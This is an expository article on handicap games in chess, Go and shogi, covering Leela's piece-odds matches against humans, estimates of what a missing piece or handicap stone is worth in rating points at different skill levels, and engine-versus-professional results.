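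Of the 38 games, 31 were at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5. The human players were rated from 1,900 to 2,463, with an average of 2,166. Leela's score of 22 out of 31 corresponds to a *performance rating* of 2,321, which is FIDE Master level. This means that a player rated 2,321 would expect the same score against these opponents in normal games. With only 31 games, the margin of error is at least 100 points in either direction.

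The figure of 2,321 may be too low for two reasons. Twelve of the seventeen players who took rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings. Leela was also set up for opponents strong enough to score 50%, so it often repeats moves to get an early draw when the opening goes badly. Weaker players tended to accept these draws, while stronger ones played on. In 17 games against titled players, Leela won 9, drew 5 and lost 3, for a performance rating of 2,417.

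After the event, the organizers checked the games with Lichess's accuracy score, a percentage based on how closely a player's moves match an engine's judgment. Nobody won at rook odds with less than 97%, while some players drew with 94% and some lost with 90% to 92%. The winning scores are high partly because a player who keeps an extra rook to the end can't have made many large mistakes. In the games Leela won, it usually reduced its deficit gradually until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then won as the opponent made further small errors.

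The other seven games were at different handicaps. Leela won both games at knight odds, one of them against the highest-rated International Master in the event. Playing without either knight, it won one game, drew three and lost one. A computer crash caused one of the draws.

### Two challenges in 2026

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games when it gave up its queen for a knight. Entrants had to reveal their identity, have a Lichess blitz rating above 2,500 and finish within 16 hours. The time control was initially 3+0, with 2+1 and 1+2 also allowed. Leela scored over 86% in about 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman raised the limit to 3+1.

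It still took several days and more than 400 games at the new speed before anyone won. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) lists grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan, Max Warmerdam, Keith Arkell and van Foreest among those who failed, although van Foreest played only three games. The winner was Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2,700, who lost more games than he won on his first day but finished with a score of 20–14. The runner-up, International Master Felix Xie, scored 25–32, and nobody else came close. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, a lot to play with one extra second per move.

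On March 21, Kaufman opened a second challenge, at 3+0, in which Leela starts without either knight. The prize was for the first player to reach at least ten wins with more wins than losses. Kaufman thought winning it would probably take someone of Xiong's caliber, but added that he could be wrong. A few days earlier, International Master Kacper Drozdowski had convincingly beaten the same bot in test games at 3+1.

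### Blitz and classical results compared

The table lists the main matches at a knight or more, with the engine's score first.

| Date | Engine gives | Time control | Opponent (rating) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2020 | knight | 15+10 | Smerdon (about 2,500) | 1–5 |
| Jul 2021 | knight | 15+10 | Wirig (grandmaster) | 3–6 |
| Mar 2024 | knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | Navara (about 2,690) | 3–7 |
| 2024 | knight | 15+10 | Lenderman (about 2,500) | 15–3 |
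| Dec 2024 | knight | slower than 3+2 | Liang (2,687) | 1½–2½ |
| Dec 2024 | knight | 3+2 | Liang (2,687) | 8–2 |
| Jan 2025 | knight | 60+30 | Benjamin (2,473) | 3½–4½ |
| Jan 2025 | knight | 3+2 | Caruana (about 2,800) | 8½–½ |
| 2025 | queen | bullet | Nakamura (about 2,800) | drawn |
| May 2025 | knight | 3+2 | Nakamura (about 2,800) | 14–2 |
| Jun 2025 | rook | 3+2 | Nakamura (about 2,800) | 9½–4½ |
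| Jul 2025 | queen | 3+0 | Ehlvest (2,532) | 3–1 |
| Nov 2025 | rook | 90+30 | Jerusalem players (average 2,166) | 22–9 |
| Mar 2026 | queen for a knight | 3+1 | Xiong (over 2,700 in blitz) | 14–20 |

At blitz, Leela can start without a knight and easily beat anyone in the world. It can also beat nearly anyone when it starts without a rook. Between February and December 2025 it played 59 fast games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose ratings averaged 2,714. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2,909.

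The engine performs much worse at classical speed. With the same handicap, its performance rating in Jerusalem was 2,321, almost 600 points lower. The Leela Chess Zero project notes that the gap in quality between blitz and classical play is usually estimated at about 500 points, so slow games may help people even more when they start with extra material. The project estimates that a classical match would be fair against an opponent rated about 2,400 at rook odds and about 2,600 at knight odds. Benjamin's narrow win fits the knight-odds estimate fairly well, since he was once rated 2,620, but that estimate rests on very few games.

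Extra time mostly helps the human. Leela moves in a second or two even when its opponent has an hour, so in a longer game the person has time to check for traps while the engine plays much the same. Its operators could let it think longer, but that might help less than in normal chess. A contributor to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024) explained that Leela has to limit its search to keep the style that works well against people.

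### How reliable the record is

The longest-running criticism is that fast games prove little. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, argued that simple oversights are far too common in blitz and bullet, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that longer games would be more interesting but said that few titled players would play them for a small prize. He also worried about cheating, which is usually obvious in blitz but much harder to detect in slow online games. He thought a strong grandmaster playing at 3+1 was not very different from a typical 2,200-rated player at 30+10. If he is right, the blitz results against strong grandmasters show roughly what handicap Leela can give a much weaker player in a slow game.

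The Leela bots passed one million online games in December 2025, about 70% of them at queen odds. These games are much less useful as evidence because opponents choose when to play, often have nothing at stake and can come back as many times as they like. Blass found one International Master who had lost 169 of his last 177 games against the knight-odds bot, which shouldn't be counted as 177 separate tests of grandmaster-level play.

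Determined opponents can also find weaknesses. The Lichess post *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how a player beat the bot with an old, sharp opening line. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of about 2,080, played 14 games at rook odds at 3+2 and drew five. In several of the draws, he blocked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth until the game ended. He lost the other nine games, but he drew as many as Nakamura. Xiong said that practice against the queen-odds bot had helped him win the 2026 challenge. Players probably do worse when they first meet these bots than they would after a few weeks of preparation.

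Most of the scores come from people connected with the engines, above all Kaufman, who hosts the Leela bots on his own computers and chooses their settings. The Lichess games are public and others check them, which makes this less of a concern. Before the Liang match, Kaufman wrote that an anonymous Israeli grandmaster had lost to the bot 5½–4½ at 20+5. Blass looked up the games and found that the grandmaster had tied 4½–4½ at 15+5 and lost one blitz game. Kaufman accepted the correction. He also reported Komodo's defeats as readily as Leela's wins. A bigger problem is the small number of classical games. There are eight against one grandmaster and 38 from Jerusalem, where no grandmasters played.

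### Forecasts that failed and forecasts that have held up

People have misjudged these matches in both directions. Before Smerdon played Komodo, Kaufman (2020) noted that most people expected a lopsided result but disagreed about who would win. By Smerdon's count, about 75% of predictions, including those of many grandmasters, favored the engine, but he won 5–1.

After that, the wrong predictions mostly underestimated the engines. In March 2024, in a reply to Kaufman's *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match* (2024), Jorge Picado predicted that Leela would not win a single game at knight odds at any time control slower than 5+3. Within months, Leela had won 14 games against Lenderman at 15+10. The same match contradicted Kaufman's view that an engine needed compensation for a knight, and his idea that rook odds would suit Nakamura at blitz was also too cautious. Laskos (2020), in *Komodo vs GM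 Smerdon knight odds match*, had earlier doubted that an engine could give a knight to the best humans at tournament speed. No elite player has tested this in a classical match, but the estimated break-even rating of 2,600 suggests that the best players would still win.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that a grandmaster rated 2,500 would "reliably crush" AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, if the engine started without its queen. The prediction is part of an argument about the limits of superintelligence. The post rates AlphaZero at about 3,500 and takes a pawn to be worth about 200 rating points, concluding that losing the queen would reduce the engine to about 1,500. With a gap of 1,000 points, the engine would score about one point in every 300 games.

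Nobody has tried this with AlphaZero, but Leela scored three points in four games against Ehlvest. The forecast is wrong if it covers chess at all speeds, but it may well be right for classical chess. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, a person needs to be close to International Master level, or about 2,400, to break even at queen odds in blitz. If slow play lowers Leela's performance by 500 to 600 rating points, as it seems to at rook odds, the break-even point in classical chess would be around 1,800 or 1,900. A 2,500-rated grandmaster would then score at least 97%. This assumes that the gap between blitz and classical is the same at queen odds as at rook odds, but all queen-odds matches so far have been at blitz or bullet.

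One commenter on the forum post questioned its choice of game rather than its arithmetic, and suggested comparing the best programs at tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, and extrapolating to domains with even richer strategies. On this view, an engine struggles without its queen because chess limits how much skill can help, and a superhuman player might recover from a worse start in a deeper game.

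## Chess: what a missing piece is worth at different levels of skill

A handicap such as an extra knight is worth more rating points when the player who receives it is stronger, so the engine matches don't give a single value for a knight. Between two beginners, an extra knight matters little, because either player may leave a piece undefended a few moves later and the lead can change hands several times. A master with an extra knight keeps it, trades off the other pieces and wins the endgame.

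*Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), a post on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, shows this effect in ordinary games. It uses more than 100,000 positions from games in which both players were rated within 10 points of 2,000. An engine judged each position in pawns, and the players' average score from an advantage of v pawns closely followed the curve

score = A + (1 − 2A) / (1 + e^(−Bv)).

B is the steepness of the curve, or how much each extra pawn raises the score. At the 2,000 level, a player who is one pawn ahead scores about 70%, the same as a player with a 150-point rating advantage. B is larger for stronger players, so the same pawn is worth more rating points to them.

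The quantity A measures how often players throw away completely won games. The University at Buffalo lecture notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025) put it at about 0.025 for players rated 2,000. A player at this level who is hopelessly behind therefore still scores the equivalent of about one win in 40 games, or one draw in 20. Weaker players throw away won games more often. According to the notes, many of the positions come from the same games, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

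### Kaufman's estimates

Larry Kaufman has published the most detailed estimates for handicap games. In 2008, he drew on the many games he had played against students after removing one of his own knights. He was rated about 2,400 and broke even with students rated about 1,800, so the knight was worth about 600 rating points. He thought it would be worth about 1,000 points against an International Master, but only about 50 between average eight-year-olds. He explained that weaker players are more likely to blunder a piece or more.

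In 2024, he published a fuller table for rapid games at 10+10, using Chess.com ratings. He also published a list of fair handicaps against Magnus Carlsen, whose rating he rounded to 2,900. The table below combines these estimates, rounded to the nearest ten points.

| Weaker player's rating | Cost of a knight (2008) | Cost of a knight (2024) | Cost of White's f-pawn (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 200 | – | – |
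| 1,100 | 300 | – | – |
| 1,400 | 400 | – | – |
| 1,600 | – | 350 | 80 |
| 1,800 | 600 | 440 | 100 |
| 2,000 | – | 570 | 120 |
| 2,200 | – | 700 | – |
| about 2,400 | 1,000 | – | – |
| 2,600 | – | – | 300 |

The two sets of estimates use different rating scales and disagree by 160 points at 1,800, but both rise steeply. They come from the judgment of one very experienced player, not from a database of games.

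Kaufman's older figure for a pawn was 200 rating points, and *A Pawn Equals 200 Rating Points* (2013) quotes his reasoning. A player who is behind in material has sometimes blundered and sometimes sacrificed a pawn for something in return. Kaufman assumed that players who are behind have, on average, compensation for half of what they have lost, an assumption he called "fair but arbitrary". He also derived the figure from the value of having the first move, which is worth about 40 points in master games. The first move counts as half a free move, so a whole free move is worth 80 points. Players usually value a pawn at two to three free moves in the opening, or about 200 points.

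François Labelle fitted a curve to Kaufman's estimates and the results of various handicap matches. In *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, the rating cost of a pawn at rating R is

c(R) = 26.59 × e^(R/1020).

This makes a pawn worth 71 rating points at a rating of 1,000, 189 at 2,000 and 414 at 2,800, so its value doubles about every 700 rating points.

### Evidence from games without handicaps

People seldom play each other at piece odds today, so the best large source of human data is ordinary games in which one player has lost material. Pav took snapshots of about four million Lichess games and estimated how much each extra piece improved a player's chances, after allowing for the difference in ratings. Every player was rated at least 1,200 and had at least five minutes.

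An extra knight was worth 97 rating points between moves 5 and 10, but more than 260 after move 40. For players who want to even up a game, Pav suggests counting a pawn as 25 rating points, a knight or bishop as 100, a rook as 175 and a queen as 375. The estimates for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, are higher, at 175 for a knight and 550 for a queen.

The estimate of 100 points for a knight is less than a third of Kaufman's estimate for a player rated 1,600. It is probably too low for handicap games, because a player who is a knight down on move 8 may be about to win it back, or may have given it up for an attack. Kaufman's students started without such compensation. When Pav left out positions where the next move was a capture, the average value of a knight over the whole game rose from 147 to 195 points. Pav also gives one value for all players together,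 so we can't tell from the results how a knight's value changes with skill.

The data show that differences in skill matter less as a game goes on. In positions after move 45, a rating point had only about half its usual effect on the result, so making up for a missing knight at that stage would take a rating advantage of nearly 500 points. Pav attributes the weaker effect of ratings to the many late positions in which one side is already winning, no matter who is playing.

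Engine experiments avoid the problem of compensation, but their results don't match the human pattern. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze set Stockfish to 20 different search depths, removed pieces in 20 different combinations, and had all the versions play each other. As expected, the effect of a missing piece varied with strength, but it was a bigger handicap for shallow-searching versions than for deep-searching ones. Hintze suggests that this is partly because the deeper versions draw more often. The ratings also needed a lot of adjustment, since the raw figures ranged from about −2,500 to 5,000.

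Even the shallowest version had an estimated rating of about 1,600, so the experiment didn't test beginner-level play. Weak engines also make different mistakes from weak people. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared an engine set to a rating of 1,500 with Lichess players rated 1,500 to 1,520. From the same advantage, the engine scored about 0.08 points more per game, and the gap was somewhat larger late in the game and with bigger advantages. Tests with engines therefore probably overstate what an extra piece is worth to a person at that level.

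### Why the textbook values mislead

In chess books, a pawn is usually worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. After the Jerusalem event, Kaufman argued in Leela Chess Zero's report that these are endgame values and don't apply to the starting position.

| Missing piece | Textbook value | Kaufman's value as a handicap |
|---|---|---|
| f-pawn | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3 | about 3 |
| Bishop | 3 | about 3.5 |
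| Rook | 5 | about 4, perhaps slightly more |
| Queen | 9 | about 8 |

The rook's value changes the most. A rook starts in a corner behind its own pawns and usually does little until trades have opened the board, whereas a knight can come into play on the first move. An engine that starts without a rook therefore has time to create problems for its opponent before the opponent can use its extra rook.

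Pav's figures partly support this. A rook was worth 1.4 knights between moves 10 and 15, and 1.6 between moves 45 and 50. The figure of 1.8 for moves 5 to 10 doesn't fit, though temporary losses are likely to distort the estimates most in those moves.

Kaufman estimates that a human would break even with Leela in classical chess at a rating of 2,600 when Leela starts without one knight, 2,400 without one rook, and perhaps 2,000 with no knights. Giving up a rook instead of a knight therefore lowers Leela's break-even rating by about 200 points, and giving up a second knight lowers it by about 600. Leela's own rating against people is uncertain, but these differences don't depend on it. The two-knight figure is the least certain because it comes from five games, three of them against 12- and 13-year-olds whose ratings were probably too low.

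The number of pieces left on the board matters too. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that Leela does much better without its queen than without its two rooks, even though textbooks value the queen at 9 points and the two rooks at 10. Part of the reason may be that nobody has trained a network specifically to play without both rooks.

### Thinking time

All these values depend on the time control. Kaufman's rule of thumb is that the same two players need about twice as large a handicap in three-minute blitz as in a slow classical game. This fits well with his estimates that Leela is an even match for a player rated 2,400 when it gives rook odds in classical chess or queen odds in 3+1 blitz. Those handicaps are worth 4 and 8 on his scale.

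In April 2025, he estimated the FIDE rating needed to break even at queen odds, with Leela playing White.

| Time control | Break-even rating |
|---|---|
| 1+0 | about 2,850 |
| 1+1 or 2+0 | 2,550 |
| 2+1 or 3+0 | 2,450 |
| 3+1 | 2,400 |
| 3+2 or 5+0 | 2,350 |
| 10+0 | about 2,200 |
| 10+5 | about 2,150 |

One extra second per move lowers the break-even rating by 300 points in a one-minute game. Without the extra second, Leela only has to avoid losing until its opponent runs out of time. The figures for rapid games are less certain because few players with a known FIDE rating had played at those speeds.

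At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was almost 600 points lower in the slow games in Jerusalem than in blitz. People usually play better with more time, which accounts for about 500 of those points. The rest could mean that a missing rook is a bigger handicap in slow games. But the two figures come from very different groups of opponents, and Leela did better in Jerusalem against the stronger players. Counting only the titled players there, the difference is about 490 points, which is no more than the extra time would explain. The slow games show that people make better use of an extra rook when they have time to think, but not that the extra time helps them more than it does in normal chess.

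### The LeelaPieceOdds games

LeelaPieceOdds is a version of the engine that offers larger and more varied handicaps, from two knights to a queen and both rooks. The forum post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts its Lichess games by handicap, time control and the human player's rating, in bands of 100 points. For each handicap, the post fits a logistic curve to the results and uses the midpoint, the human rating at which the two sides would be even, as an estimate of Leela's strength.

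These estimates are probably too high. The author won slightly more often than the charts predicted for a player of the same rating, and guessed that the curves overrate Leela by a couple of hundred points. One possible reason is that people who start winning move to a smaller handicap or stop playing, while those who keep losing stay interested. Another is that Leela replies quickly and people copy its pace, so they play worse than they do against other people. A commenter added that players may resign early because the games are unrated and they can always get a rematch.

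Few people strong enough to beat Leela at the smaller handicaps had played it, so the curves for those handicaps extend well beyond the results. One user with more than a thousand games caused a spike in one chart. The author found no comparable set of handicap games between people, so the charts can't separate the effect of the missing pieces from Leela's unusual skill at playing without them.

Experience with the bot also matters. One commenter with a blitz rating of about 2,470 needed some 70 games at 5+3 to get above 50% at queen odds. Another, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, lost several times at queen odds but later beat the bot when it started without its bishops and knights. It took nine games and about 40 minutes. That handicap left Leela with only a queen and two rooks, and after a few trades it had so few possible moves that the beginner could check each one. The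 commenter expected to lose if Leela started without its queen and a rook instead, which is a larger handicap by the textbook values but leaves Leela two more pieces for making threats.

### A knight against a weak and a strong opponent

From Kaufman's estimates, we can calculate how strong an engine must be to start without a knight and still play its opponent evenly. The required rating is the opponent's rating plus the knight's value in rating points at that level. The last column shows the expected score of an engine rated 3,000, using the Elo formula.

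| Opponent's rating | Cost of the knight | Engine rating needed for 50% | Expected score of a 3,000-rated engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 350 | 1,950 | 99.8% |
| 2,000 | 570 | 2,570 | 92% |
| 2,200 | 700 | 2,900 | 64% |
| 2,400 | 1,000 | 3,400 | 9% |

The rows mix rating scales and estimates from different years, so the percentages are rough. Between the first row and the last, the opponent improves by 800 points, but the engine's net advantage falls by 1,450. The rating gap shrinks by 800 points, and the missing knight is worth 650 points more. The stronger side has to improve faster than the weaker one to keep giving the same handicap. In Kaufman's 2024 table, when the weaker player improves from 1,800 to 2,000, the player giving the knight has to improve by 328 points to stay even.

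Labelle's curve implies that there is a limit to this. Suppose handicaps add up, so that if A can give B a pawn and B can give C a pawn, A can give C two. Each extra pawn then costs more rating points than the last. Adding up the pawns from a rating of R to infinity gives

largest possible handicap = 1020 / c(R).

That is 14 pawns against a player rated 1,000, 5.4 against one rated 2,000 and 3.0 against one rated 2,600. On this curve, even an infinitely high rating would barely be enough to give a strong grandmaster knight odds.

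Kaufman's 2024 table has a similar limit. He assumed that perfect play was worth about 4,000 rating points, enough to start without two knights against a player rated 2,000 in rapid chess, or without a queen and a pawn against one rated 1,600. Fifteen months later, he estimated that Leela could start without a queen against players rated 2,150 to 2,200 at about the same speed. Both limits are based on the stronger side playing much as it would in a normal game. Leela exceeded both because its developers had trained it to play without particular pieces against opponents who make human mistakes.

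## Go and shogi: handicaps as a unit of skill

Go players measure handicaps in stones and built their ranking system around that unit. Stones allow finer adjustments than chess handicaps, where players have only a few pieces to choose from and the difference between one handicap and the next is often large.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Players score points for the territory they control, and whoever has more points at the end wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White gets compensation points called *komi*, usually 6.5 or 7.5. The half point prevents draws.

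In Go, each amateur rank of difference is supposed to equal one handicap stone. If the players are four ranks apart, the weaker player puts four stones on the board before White's first move. The usual maximum is nine.

### What a stone is worth in points

Two handicap stones are usually estimated to be worth about 18 points, less than twice the 13 or 14 points that an extra move at the start is worth. Black would have played first anyway, so one stone replaces Black's normal opening move and only the other is an extra move. Black also gains because White gets no komi, but komi is worth only half a move.

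The blogger antti (2020), in *Table*, explains why a move is worth twice the komi. Suppose Black passes at the start of an even game with a komi of 6.5. White now has the first move, so for the two sides to have swapped places exactly, Black has to receive 6.5 points instead of giving them. The difference is 13 points, which is the value of the move Black gave up. By this reckoning, n stones are worth n − ½ moves, so two stones are worth one and a half moves, or 19.5 points.

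Handicaps therefore don't add up consistently. In a "one-stone" game, the weaker player takes Black without komi, which is worth half a move. If A and B are even at one stone, and so are B and C, the two gaps total 13 points, but a two-stone handicap from A gives C 19.5 points.

If ranks are a full move apart, the usual handicap is also half a stone too small. In the thread by Uberdude and Pio2001, gennan points out that players five ranks apart would need a six-stone handicap with komi for an even game. *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis* (2020), from the Online Go Server, therefore predicts that White will win more than half of all handicap games.

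KataGo, a free engine that estimates the score as well as the chance of winning, can put a value on each handicap. The table gives direct estimates from antti and from *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, followed by the number of points White needs to make the game even by KataGo's estimate.

| Stones | Extra moves | Direct estimate (antti) | Direct estimate (*Standard Go Positions*) | Points needed for an even game (antti) |
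|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 17.9 | 18.4 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 30.8 | 32.1 | 35 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 64 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 72.4 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 92 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 98.7 | 96 | 108 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 110.7 | 107.3 | 122.5 |

The last column exists because the direct estimates were inconsistent. KataGo put White 110.7 points behind at nine stones, but when antti gave White 110 points, KataGo still rated Black ahead. Human games give similar values. In *KataGo : How many stones ?*, Bill Spight says he analyzed handicap games between professionals in 1976 and found about 13¾ points per stone, which makes nine stones worth 117.

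By KataGo's figures in the last column, each added stone is worth between 12.5 and 16.5 points, with no upward trend. This doesn't support some players' belief that the later stones are worth more than the earlier ones because White runs out of room.

### What a stone is worth in rating points

A handicap stone is worth roughly the same number of points on the board at every level, but its value in rating points rises steeply with skill. According to *Expected winrates based on Glicko2 ratings*, the European formula gives a player a 56% chance of beating an opponent one rank weaker at 15 kyu, 64% at 1 dan and 76% at 7 dan. These chances correspond to Elo gaps of about 42, 100 and 200 points. The Online Go Server's conversion rises more slowly, to 66% at 7 dan.

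Estimates for stronger players continue the trend. François Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* cites statistics in which each point of komi changes Black's chance of winning by 3.1 percentage points. Labelle extrapolates boldly from this to about 300 Elo points per stone for professionals. KataGo's evaluation implies a higher figure, about 520 points. It gives Black a 95.3% chance of winning when Black has two stones and White gets the normal komi, which puts Black exactly one move ahead.

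Some rating systems give a handicap stone the same Elo value at every level. The American Go Association assumes about 270 points per stone, which Labelle considers clearly too much for weak players. The Pandanet server's system implies only about 50, which is reasonable for its typical player, who is around 4 kyu.

The European Go Database attributes the rise to stronger players' more consistent results. As a rough estimate, if final margins follow a normal curve and one rank shifts the average margin by 13¾ points, the European win rates imply a standard deviation of about 90 points at 15 kyu, 38 at 1 dan and 20 at 7 dan. The komi statistics imply about 13 for professionals. A weak player can easily gain or lose a stone's worth of points several times in one game, while in professional games that amount is about as large as the typical variation in the final margin.

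The European Go Federation's interim formula, which gave the length of the Go skill chain, also converts larger handicaps into rating points. It assumes that 100 European rating points equal one stone. In the thread by Uberdude and Pio2001, gennan reports that this has held to within about 10 points over 20 years in the middle kyu ranks, which supply most of the handicap data.

| Player receiving the stones | 2 stones | 5 stones | 9 stones |
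|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 50 | 160 | 330 |
| 10 kyu | 80 | 250 | 540 |
| 1 kyu | 140 | 490 | 1,280 |
| 5 dan | 250 | 1,070 | – |

The handicap values are in Elo points. One cell is empty because a player would need a rating above 3,200, the formula's ceiling, to give a 5 dan nine stones. That ceiling is an assumption about perfect play.

A two-stone handicap is worth about five times as many Elo points at 5 dan as at 20 kyu, a range of roughly 1,550 points. Kaufman's 2008 estimates of the value of an extra knight in chess also rise fivefold, over a range of 1,500 points. Neither set of figures is reliable enough to give much weight to so close a match. Still, the value of a handicap seems to rise with skill at about the same rate in both games, even though the handicaps are very different.

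### Professional ranks

The European Go Database sets amateur ranks 100 points apart but professional ranks only 30 apart, from 2,700 for 1 dan to 2,940 for 9 dan. A 9-dan professional is therefore less than two and a half stones stronger than a 1-dan professional, even though they are eight ranks apart.

This is partly because the two kinds of rank have different purposes. Amateur ranks are for setting handicaps. Professional organizations award ranks for tournament results and don't normally take them away, so an aging 9 dan may be weaker than a young 5 dan.

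A full stone is also too coarse a unit at this level. In the federation's interim formula, 30 European points are worth about 65 Elo points at the bottom of the professional scale and 115 at the top, compared with about 90 for one amateur rank around 1 dan. Although professional ranks are close together in stones, the difference in win rate between them is similar to that between amateur ranks near 1 dan.

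### Playing safe with extra stones

The best engines can give professionals two stones. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that the Chinese engine FineArt wins about 90% of such games online, at one minute per move. These are casual games, unlike KataGo's July 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player.

Vargo's experiments show that the result of a handicap game can depend heavily on how the weaker side plays. In the first test, KataGo searched 1,600 positions per move and gave three stones to a version of itself limited to 35. The weaker version was about as strong as an early network of another engine, Leela Zero, that had reached professional level. The stronger side won 24 games and lost 11. Vargo then repeated the test with an update that made KataGo play more conservatively when it received stones, and the stronger side won 7 games and lost 28.

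That is a swing of about 375 rating points, though the stronger side had not changed. At five stones, with White searching 8,000 positions, the result went from 6–4 for White to 10–0 for Black. Vargo calls the tests unscientific, and they included only a few dozen games. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, had warned that tests of the first kind probably overestimate the handicap an engine can give, because professionals also play safe when they are ahead.

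### Shogi and its ladder of handicaps

Shogi, or Japanese chess, uses a 9×9 board and gives each side 20 pieces, including one rook and one bishop. Its most distinctive rule is that players keep captured pieces as their own and can later *drop* one onto an empty square instead of making a normal move, with a few restrictions. Most pieces can also promote to stronger ones on the far side of the board.

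In shogi, as in chess, the stronger player gives a handicap by removing some of their own pieces. The traditional series of handicaps starts with the removal of a lance, a weak piece that moves only straight forward.

| Handicap | Pieces removed | Approximate rank gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lance | left lance | 2 |
| Bishop | bishop | 3 |
| Rook | rook | 4 |
| Rook and lance | rook, left lance | 5 |
| Two pieces | rook, bishop | 6–7 |
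| Four pieces | rook, bishop, both lances | 8–9 |
| Six pieces | rook, bishop, both lances, both knights | 10 or more |

For a gap of one rank, the weaker player usually just moves first. Clubs use different scales, so the rank gaps are only a guide. In the forum thread *Handicap vs pro?*, one player recommends the two-piece handicap against a professional for anyone from 2 dan to 2 kyu, a range of four ranks, partly because it is the most popular handicap and has the best textbooks.

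Yamashita (2021), in *将棋の駒落ちの強化学習* ("Reinforcement learning for handicap shogi"), trained one program on even games and six of these handicaps (all except rook-and-lance). The program learned by playing 9.8 million games against itself. During training, the system automatically weakened the side with the extra pieces until each side won half the time, which required finding the gap in strength that cancels each handicap. The finished program played at a high-dan level on either side, even in six-piece handicap games.

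### Engines against shogi professionals

Shogi has no equivalent of Leela's long record at chess odds. In 2017, the engine Ponanza beat the Meijin, the holder of one of shogi's most prestigious titles. According to *将棋AI* ("Shogi AI"; 上山, 2023), that win ended the contests between people and programs.

The most useful estimate comes from Kaufman, in *The Stockfish of shogi*, a forum thread from January 2020. Kaufman was also the top-rated shogi player in the United States. Against Dolphin, a free engine rated about 1,000 Elo points above the best human, he needed a handicap of both the rook and the bishop to have a decent chance, even with three times as much thinking time. Yet he had beaten several former or near world champions with only a rook handicap, and one of them with only a bishop handicap.

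Kaufman concluded from simulations that Dolphin should beat the Meijin in rapid games while playing without its bishop, though he had not heard of anyone trying this. If he is right, a bishop is worth less than about 1,000 rating points even against the best human player.

Games between engines suggest that even small advantages matter a great deal at the top level. Shogi players have long considered the first move an advantage. In the final league of the World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2026, the side that moved first won 83.9% of the time, according to Hiru News' *ai programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*. That makes the first move worth about 290 rating points, though it is a smaller handicap than a lance. Only eight programs played in the league, so the figure is imprecise, but it is far too high to be due to chance.

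### How a lead lasts in the three games

In chess, captured pieces leave the game permanently, so trades help a player who starts a knight ahead. Each trade also removes some of the complications that the stronger player needs. But chess has draws, so a stronger player who can't fully recover may still save half a point.

In Go, the extra stones matter less individually as the board fills up around them, but an 18-point lead at the start is still 18 points at the end unless Black loses some of it. In a 240-move game, White has to gain an average of only 0.15 points per move to catch up from two stones, but almost a full point per move to catch up from nine. Each settled area leaves White less room to catch up. Morse describes the player with the stones as playing against time and space more than against the opponent, and agrees that a long, memorized sequence that fills a corner helps protect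 the lead.

Trades don't simplify shogi as they do chess, because players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. A capture therefore shifts the material balance twice as much as in chess. A player who starts without a rook and captures the opponent's would be even on material in chess, but is a rook ahead in shogi. The piece removed at the start never returns, but a lead in material is easier to reverse than in chess, and the leader can't trade down to a quiet endgame.

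These rules suggest that a large material handicap should be easier to overcome in shogi than in chess, and Kaufman's estimate fits. Komodo was probably about 1,000 points stronger than Smerdon when it gave him a knight and lost 5–1. Kaufman expected a shogi engine with a similar advantage to beat the Meijin after giving up a bishop, the second most powerful piece. Cauwet and colleagues list fewer levels of depth for shogi than for chess, which would point the other way, although both numbers are shaky. The comparison between the two handicaps is also loose, because a bishop is a different share of a shogi army than a knight is of a chess army, and nobody seems to have played the shogi match.

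Go and chess have about the same depth in rating points but very different rules for keeping a lead, yet the effect of a handicap grows at a similar rate in both games as players improve. Players' consistency probably explains this better than the rules do, since stronger players in any game make fewer mistakes that would give back a lead.

A game's depth limits the rating gap between two players, but it doesn't explain why a rook is a smaller chess handicap than the textbooks suggest, or why cautious play was worth 375 points in Vargo's three-stone games. For a particular handicap, it is more useful to know how many chances the leader has to make a mistake, how much of the lead each mistake loses, and whether the leader can shorten the game.

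## Go in July 2026: Shin Jin-seo against KataGo with two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games in Seoul against the engine KataGo, taking a two-stone handicap in each. He lost the first game and won the other two. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017 without a handicap, and engines have become much stronger since.

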